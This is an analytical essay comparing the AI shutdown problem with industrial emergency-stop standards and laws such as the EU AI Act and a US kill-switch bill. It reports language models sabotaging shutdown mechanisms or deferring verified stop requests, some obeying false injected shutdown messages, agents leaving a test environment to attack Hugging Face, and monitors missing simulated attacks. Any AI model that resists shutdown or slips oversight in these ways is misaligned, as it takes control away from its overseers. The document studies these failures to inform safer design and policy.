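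*Utility indifference*, a technique of Armstrong's, adds a correction to the shutdown score for each action the agent might take, so that the agent expects the same score whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues proved that the resulting agent shuts down when someone presses the button and until then acts exactly as if nobody will. This is close to what safe interruptibility requires of a learner.

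An agent that considers only the cases in which its shutdown button is not pressed may arrange its own shutdown whenever it expects bad news. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent can build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands on tails. With the arm in place, the only cases in which the button is not pressed are heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. Soares and colleagues, who showed this problem, concluded that the shutdown problem remained open.

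#### The off-switch game

Another approach makes the agent unsure what people want. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act without human oversight, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether it goes ahead. Wängberg and colleagues' *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) sets out the payoffs: the robot aims to maximise the person's utility, switching off is worth zero, and only the person knows what the action is worth.

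Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that its action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, a person who always judges correctly will allow the good action and block the bad one, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working.

The robot has less reason to wait for a person who makes mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly 20% of the time, waiting is worth 4, and at 40% it is worth 2, the same as acting at once. The robot also has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8, while waiting for someone who errs 5% of the time is worth 9.4.

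*The Veto Variable* (2026) also cites a result by Carey that a robot with mistaken beliefs about a person's values or rationality can remain incorrigible. In the example, the robot wrongly believes that the person chooses at random. It therefore values waiting at 1 and acting at 2, so it bypasses the person, who would have been right every time.

An emergency stop cannot depend on this judgement. A conveyor stops even when a visitor who knows nothing about the machine presses the button by mistake.

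#### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved more general results that do not assume a utility function. They concern agents that act as if they had beliefs and preferences, and make no assumption about what such agents experience. The agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice changes only the probability of a press. The first theorem has six conditions:

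- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- It predicts what it would do at the next step and uses the prediction to choose now.
- It is indifferent to whether it tried to manipulate the button, as long as everything else is the same.
- Moving probability between outcomes it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
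- If it prefers one prospect to another, it also prefers a higher chance of the first.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what happens without a press, and to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one.

The second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. It adds the assumption of *completeness*, meaning that the agent can rank any two prospects or is exactly indifferent between them. In Thornley's example, an agent looks for facts during a short or a long run and finds between zero and five in either. It prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. By the theorem, the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them, so in at least 30 it has a reason to care whether it shuts down early.

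The third theorem concerns patience. A useful agent should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. Given completeness and similar conditions, such an agent would give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. More patient agents will give up more, so making an agent better at long tasks also makes it more willing to use resources to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed.

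Developers could try to break the third condition of the first theorem, which looks the easiest to break, by training an agent to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley doubts that this would be enough, because the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference it met in training, or its aversion might be too weak to resist an unusually large reward. Nobody can yet inspect a neural network well enough to rule out either possibility. An assessor would face the same difficulty as in testing for avoidance, where a test covers only the behaviour on the assessor's list.

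Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the best reply. Thornley's agent chooses before anyone has asked it to stop, but a request to stop changes the situation because it is evidence that carrying on may be harmful. An agent that cares about human preferences will not be indifferent between obeying the request and defying it, so the third condition fails without any special training about buttons. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

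The reply is stronger for Thorstad's purpose than for a machinery standard. Thorstad considers whether agents would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, and accepts that some will resist in less serious situations. An emergency stop has to work in those situations too. The robot that locks the gate also acts before anyone asks it to shut down, so there is no request for it to learn from.

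#### Remedies and their limits

Thornley himself proposes giving up completeness. Thorstad describes agents built by Cullen and colleagues that have preferences only between runs of the same length. In small grid worlds, they learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time available while choosing almost at random how long to run. Thorstad objects that such an agent misses out on coins, because when pressing a button would extend a run from two steps to five, it extends the run only about half the time, however many coins it could collect. A factory owner might accept that kind of loss, since few owners want a robot that extends its own operating time.

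*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) gives an assistant five separate utilities and ranks them by weight. In order, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights must be far enough apart that the assistant never gains by giving up safety for the task. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 would satisfy the conditions if the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the smallest penalty for an irreversible effect is 0.1. Acting without approval then lowers the total utility by 68, while changes in truthfulness, side effects and the task can together raise it by at most 67.

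Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal assistant waits for approval whenever it can. Such an assistant is more like a machine that needs permission for each movement than one that runs until somebody stops it, so a robot working this way and making ten decisions a second would need ten approvals a second.

A second theorem covers several rounds, assistants that start other agents, and small errors in what the assistant has learned. It applies only to assistants that give little weight to future rewards. Each safety margin must exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and B is an upper limit on the reward in one round. The margin that protects against irreversible effects is smaller than the fourth weight, and the ranking makes B more than 4.5 times that weight. These conditions can all hold only if γ is below 0.1. An assistant with such a discount factor gives a reward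 two steps away less than a hundredth of its full weight, so the theorem does not cover the patient agents Thornley worries about.

Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent that someone has tampered with will ever violate corrigibility, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Before developers could apply the framework to current language models, they would still have to find ways of learning the five utilities.

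Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes giving an AI the main goal of being turned off. Its second goal is to do useful work when it cannot reach the off switch. The AI runs inside a deliberately weak enclosure, which is inside a strong one, and the off switch is between the two. An AI capable enough to worry its developers should be able to leave the weak enclosure, and it would then switch itself off, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, had described such behaviour as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities.

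Conitzer sets out what a proof would have to assume:

- Every dangerous level of capability has a lower level above which an AI can already escape the weak enclosure.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before building a more powerful one.
- That AI does switch itself off at once.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

The last assumption depends on people, who might strengthen the weak enclosure each time to get their AI back to work. An AI could also do damage to get itself shut down, or shut itself down after people have come to depend on it. Soares and colleagues earlier raised the related concern that an AI might manipulate people into pressing the button, which Goldstein and Robinson consider less serious.

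Even if Conitzer's proposal works, it is an automatic trip, not an emergency stop, because no person decides to use it. It also gives the agent a reason to seek shutdown, which safe interruptibility is meant to prevent.

### A stop within the agent's reach

The emergency stop button on a lathe works partly because the lathe cannot interfere with it. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials, despite explicit instructions not to. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a model controlling a robot dog interfered with the shutdown mechanism in 3 of 10 physical trials. The stop button in those trials relied on software that the model could alter.

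#### Two readings of the tests

Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was told to finish a set of maths problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. When the team made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model complied in all 1,000 trials. It did so even when told that a newer model would replace it. Two OpenAI models complied in all 500 of their trials. All three models also complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the task.

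The team concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour in this setting better than a drive to survive. It did not claim that the wording of its instructions would work elsewhere. A reader replied that the models may still reason that avoiding shutdown helps them finish a task, but give explicit instructions more weight. Developers could not write an instruction against every unwanted action that such reasoning might lead to.

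If ambiguity is the cause, a standard could require the agent's instructions to give a stop priority over every task. An assessor could easily check that the instruction is there, but would also need evidence that it works. By the calculation used earlier for avoidance tests, 1,000 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only for the wording and setting tested. A clause requiring "clear" instructions would not be enough, because Google DeepMind found that another group's clarified instructions worked less well than its own in the same environment.

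If an agent interferes with its stop because of how it reasons about the task, no wording of its instructions is a reliable safeguard, so the requirement has to limit what the agent can access. The manufacturer would list everything the agent can alter, and the assessor would check that no part of the stop is on the list. This protects people whichever explanation of the interference is correct, so a committee would not have to settle that question first. Engineers usually argue for a segregated stop on the same grounds, and here the separation would cover software permissions as well as wiring.

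#### Requests that the agent can refuse

Many stops for software agents are only messages that the agent reads and decides whether to obey. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted such messages into recorded sessions of programming and other computer work. They ran 63,000 tests on seven current models, which could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorised operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers.

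On the command-line tasks, the failure rate ranged from zero for Anthropic's Fable 5 to 11.7% for Qwen 3.8 27B. In the developers' conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models gave finishing their work first as the reason.

Biyani and colleagues also tested the models without signatures. The table gives the results for command-line tasks, including 32 tests per model in which a false shutdown request appeared in the data the model was reading.

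| Model | Failed to comply with a genuine request | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

The models that obeyed most readily were generally the easiest to stop with a false message. Anyone who can put text in front of an agent can therefore try to stop it. With signatures, Fable 5's failure rate fell from 23% to 0% and Qwen's from 47.5% to 11.7%, but DeepSeek's rose slightly, from 6.7% to 8.5%.

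None of these messages is an emergency stop in ISO's sense, because they all depend on the agent's cooperation. They could still be useful as a gentler first step, with a separate stop for when the agent refuses.

### No obvious safe state

Software agents can have the same problem as the Siemens walking robot, which falls if someone cuts its power. Suppose an agent is replacing a company's insurance. If someone halts it after it has cancelled the old policy but before it has bought the new one, the company is uninsured, so stopping the agent has not controlled the hazard.

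Database designers solve part of this problem by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. An agent that moves money between two accounts in the same database can therefore stop at any moment without losing the money. The method does not extend easily to changes across two insurers' separate systems, or to an email that somebody has already read.

Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that has begun to construct a building. Stopping all its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby. Taking down what it has built might require parts of the agent to keep running for hours or days. They conclude that it is difficult even to specify what "shut down" means for a sufficiently intelligent agent.

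If a person has to work out what a sudden halt would leave behind before stopping an agent, that conflicts with the rule in ISO 13850 that nobody should have to consider the effects before pressing the button. Someone watching an agent work through a company's accounts may have no idea what those effects would be.

Machinery engineers can handle an interruption partway through a task with a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to rest under control before removing the power. Perez similarly distinguishes the simple stop of an escalator from the sequenced shutdown of a process plant. The software equivalent would be a small program, separate from the agent, that completes or reverses the current step and then cuts off the agent's access. If the agent has a fixed list of permitted actions, an assessor could check this program by considering an interruption in the middle of each action.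 That becomes impractical if the agent can write and run its own programs, because nobody can list the half-finished states in advance.

Relying on the agent to tidy up before it stops is riskier. In one of Biyani and colleagues' tests, Kimi confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine but postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted a repair it had finished. Submitting the repair first might have been tidier, but an operator cannot easily tell an agent that needs another minute to reach a safe state from one that is continuing its task.

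#### Whether the button comes too late

Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *The “big red button” is too late*, object to relying on a button at all. They argue that even if Orseau and Armstrong's method works, someone still has to notice that the agent is misbehaving, and by then it may have done the damage. They also note that a person may have no way to see the problem, citing Volkswagen's cars, which detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

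One proposal is to test the agent repeatedly while it works. A layer of software beneath the agent occasionally copies it and places the copy in a simulation, where it faces a situation with a known right answer. The original keeps working and receives no information about the test. If the copy fails, a minimal shutdown system takes control of the original's sensors and motors, puts the machine in an orderly state and then turns it off.

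One example is a rescue robot that is rewarded for reporting injured people and learns that it can get more reward by injuring people itself. Testing it in a simulated disaster might reveal this before it hurts anyone. An emergency stop could help only once somebody saw the robot attack.

The proposal depends on the agent not recognising the simulation, and Arnold and Scheutz acknowledge that passing a test does not guarantee good behaviour. Current models sometimes raise the possibility that they are being tested. In one version of Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini questioned in 89% of its non-compliant trials whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Biyani and colleagues found that tests built from real developers' conversations were harder to recognise than those built from benchmarks, so more realistic tests may help.

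Monitoring an agent's real behaviour is another way to act earlier. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI has an AI monitor that alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. In tests of Anthropic's monitoring, the monitor missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

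Arnold and Scheutz say that a button should be only one form of back-up, and ISO 13850 already treats it as a back-up. Their objection therefore applies mainly to assuming that an interruptible agent is safe. The button is still needed when tests and monitors miss something.

### How far the stop reaches

On a production line, a designer can mark each button's span of control on a floor plan. An agent may run on several computers at once, start other programs or hand work to other agents, and halting the original process does not necessarily halt any of these. Strong AI systems run across many computers, as Axios notes, so shutting off one computer would not stop them.

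The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* separates what makes a system hard to turn off from the question of motive. Engineers build important software to survive the loss of a computer or a power supply. A second contactor makes a stop more reliable, but a second copy of the agent makes it less reliable because the stop has to reach both copies. Programs that copy themselves are even harder to stop, and a system can spread faster than people can react.

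An agent's planning can widen the gap. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent with utility indifference that writes the control software for construction machinery. Making the machinery obey the shutdown button would take a little extra effort. They prove that the agent will not give up any progress toward its normal goal to do this, however bad the result would be if someone pressed the button. The agent would shut down when asked, but the machinery would keep moving. Nayebi addresses this by requiring every agent that an assistant starts to inherit the assistant's five utilities.

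Perez describes two events in 2026 that show stops with spans that were too small and too large. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test began to communicate, and 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, but had no means of halting the agents themselves. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. ISO requires people to be able to tell which hazard each emergency stop is for, but Hugging Face did not know who could stop the agents.

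In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, a much larger span than the government had asked for.

Some developers now let the operator choose how much a stop covers. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs to use other services, so the operator does not have to find every running copy. This works only for services that check those credentials, so a program the agent has already started elsewhere could continue if it does not need them.

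A proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, comes closer to the wiring of an emergency stop. AI chips would run only while they had a valid licence, as a motor runs only while current flows through its emergency button. Withdrawing the licence would halt everything running on those chips, including any copy of an agent that nobody knew about. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need to be harder to get around, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate.

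A stop with such a wide span would also halt any harmless work on the same chips. *Can't we just unplug it?* warns that as people come to depend on a system, turning it off does more damage and more of them have a reason to object. If a hospital's records system ran on those chips, whoever decided whether to withdraw the licence would have to consider the patients first.

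## What have lawmakers and standards bodies asked for?

Lawmakers and standards bodies have mostly asked for a way to stop AI systems, which a company can provide with a working switch even if its system has learned to resist being stopped. They have rarely asked that systems not learn to resist, and a US bill that addresses resistance treats it as an incident to report afterwards.

### Before 2020

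In February 2017, about eight months after Orseau and Armstrong published their paper, the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on civil law rules for robotics. Its annex contained a model licence under which designers should include obvious "kill switches". A robot with a working switch would have complied even if it had learned to keep away from its operator.

The European Commission's expert group on AI included a voluntary checklist in its 2019 ethics guidelines. The group asked developers of self-learning or autonomous systems whether they had provided a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. It also asked whether the procedure would end the whole process, end part of it or hand control to a person. Neither question covers what the system learns from being stopped.

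In 2017 the engineering association IEEE started P7009, a project on fail-safe design for autonomous systems, and it published the standard in 2024. The project's stated aims included procedures for measuring and certifying how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. A robot that stays indoors to avoid interruptions has not failed in this sense, but a standard with graded tests could suitably have limited how often a trained agent avoids its stop.

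### The EU's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants. The people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The system must then halt in a safe state. The Act requires this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it gives the ability to stop the system to assigned overseers rather than to anyone nearby.

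Suppose a recruitment program keeps learning while in use, and its overseer interrupts it whenever it gives an applicant a borderline score. If interruptions reduce its reward, the program may learn to give fewer borderline scores and more clear rejections. It would still meet the requirement for a stop, because the stop button would work.

Article 15 of the Act comes closer to the problem. It requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. An assessor could argue that this covers the recruitment program, since its scores affect which cases the overseer interrupts and therefore what the program learns next. But the rule is about biased outputs and does not mention interruptions.

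Neither article applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the supporting standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The wording of Article 14 has not changed since its adoption, according to *Article 14*, an online copy checked against the official text.

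The standard meant to turn Article 14 into detailed requirements, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing a system's output, and for a "safe state transition". Other clauses cover how quickly a person must react and what to do when no human could intervene in time. Developers would also test for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. No heading refers to how a system's behaviour changes after people stop it, though a broader clause could cover it.

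The German public enquiry on the draft ran until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. To speed up their AI standards, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft could skip the formal vote if its enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then be left for the next version. If the committee uses this route for prEN 18229-3, a request for a clause on learned avoidance could not affect the first edition.

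### Machines that change after sale

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It keeps the requirement for emergency-stop devices and adds rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic". Such a machine's control system must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

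The rule requires that people be able to correct the machine at all times. This resembles corrigibility, but the rule does not require that the machine be free of any learned tendency to avoid correction.

The regulation's risk assessment rule might apply more broadly. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards they can foresee as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. Learned avoidance is foreseeable from the 2016 paper, but no designer intends it, so a manufacturer could argue that the rule does not apply.

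The 2026 amendments also stop Article 14 of the AI Act from applying directly to AI safety components in machines. Instead, the European Commission has to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act, so the draft standard on human oversight may apply to factory robots.

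The learning program in the warehouse robot would probably fall outside these requirements anyway. The amended definition of an AI safety component covers components that are intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. The legislators explained that software intended only for automation or better performance does not serve a safety function. If the program learned to keep the robot indoors, some work would go undone, but this would not put anyone in danger.

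The legislators did recognise learning systems as a separate field of expertise. Organisations that want to assess high-risk AI under the Act must specify which technologies they can assess, using a list of codes that includes one for "AI systems that learn from their environment". The code describes an assessor's competence and doesn't add any requirement that those systems must meet.

### Controllability and interruptibility

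In 2024, ISO and the IEC published TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. They call an AI system controllable if a person or another outside agent can intervene in its functioning. The specification covers how control passes between the system and a person, and how developers can test the handover. Such tests could reveal problems like those Conrad and colleagues found in drones. But a system can meet this definition even if it has learned to behave in ways that make people intervene less often.

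A second document, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until 16 February 2026.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 paper by OpenAI researchers, uses "interruptibility" to mean the ability to turn an agent off, and suggests that users should always be able to start an orderly shutdown. This emphasis is nearly the opposite of Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 definition, under which an agent can be safely interruptible even if the wire to its stop button has been cut. Such an agent would not be interruptible in OpenAI's sense. A rule that required "interruptibility" without defining it could therefore mean either property.

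### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal for stopping advanced AI is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It covers an AI system if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

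Such a company would have to "maintain a technical capability" to do four things:

- stop the system from running for users (stop "inference")
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps through the director of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, but would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. For the smallest company covered, that is about two weeks' revenue from the system.

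The table compares the bill with the rules for an emergency stop.

| | Emergency stop (ISO 13850) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Anyone who can reach the device | The company, or the Secretary by order |
| When | In an actual or impending emergency | An order requires an incident that has already occurred |
| Availability | At all times | The company must maintain the capability, but a defect corrected within 30 days of discovery is not a violation |
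| Weighing the effects first | Nobody should need to | The Secretary's order must be proportionate |
| Restarting | Only after a deliberate reset and a separate start command | No procedure, apart from appeals against the order |

The 30-day allowance is the largest departure from machinery practice. A company that found its kill switch did not work and repaired it four weeks later would not have broken the law. The bill also does not limit how often the switch may fail or require it to be independent of the AI system, whereas an emergency-stop relay is usually independent of the machine's controller.

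The bill's covered incidents include a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction or concealing its actions from a shutdown mechanism. The company would have to report either incident within 15 days, and either could lead to an order. But the bill does not require companies to build systems without a tendency to resist shutdown, or to test for that tendency before release.

Lieu and Moran's bill does not require companies to report incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", so a company that saw its model disable a shutdown script in a laboratory test would not have to report it. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face two days before the bill was introduced. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model. OpenAI could argue that the attack was exempt,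 but a regulator could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment.

In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If Congress didn't, he would have to reintroduce it.

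#### Who decides, and what stops?

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (*Lawfare*, 2026), Klaassen and Frazier object that lawmakers' kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who activates the switch, what it shuts off and when using it is justified.

The bill answers the question of who decides more clearly than it answers the other two. It names the official, allows the company to ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and provides for review by a federal appeals court, although asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order. The bill is less clear about what the switch shuts off. An order could cover one account or a system used by millions of people, and the bill leaves that choice to the Secretary's judgment of what is proportionate.

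The conditions for an order are also broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, even if it causes no harm. Read literally, this would cover a chatbot that tried to flatter users when its developer wanted it to inform them.

Even a loose legal standard would add something to current US law. The June order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models is an example. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards.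 It lifted the restrictions later that month.

### Why is the other requirement missing?

Lawmakers and standards bodies may have left out safe interruptibility because it was too immature to require. For standards, there is good evidence that a general requirement would have been premature, since nobody had an accepted test for neural networks. But it is conjecture that this was the actual reason. A draft or minutes showing that a committee considered the property and dropped it would be better evidence.

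The immaturity of safe interruptibility explains much less about why laws omit it, since legislators often set a broad requirement and leave the details to standards. The EU already has a broad requirement that self-evolving machines be correctable at all times. It could have written an equally broad one about machines learning to avoid interruptions.

A second possibility is that engineers thought keeping the stop separate from the learner was enough. For machinery, this explanation has the best documentary support. In its example classification, TR 5469 allows AI to learn during operation only if the AI cannot affect the safety function. The report is evidence that engineers relied on separation, but not that they had considered learned avoidance and decided that separation was enough to address it.

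The US bill does not require separation, so separation cannot explain it. Lieu and Moran proposed a switch even though Lieu warned, when he introduced the bill, that powerful AI systems may "resist human intervention", as Roll Call reported.

The third explanation, that the people who study learning agents and the people who write machinery standards had little contact, is not sufficient on its own. The paper's references suggest that this was true in 2016. But by 2024 the committee behind TR 5469 had written about reward hacking and safe exploration, two problems that *AI Safety Gridworlds* tested alongside safe interruptibility in 2017, so some ideas from AI safety research had reached functional safety engineers.

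The evidence on software laws does not clearly favour any of the three. A simpler guess is that legislators respond to visible events. An agent that breaks into another company's systems makes the news, and a kill switch is an obvious response, whereas a program that gradually learns to avoid its overseer may leave no incident to report.
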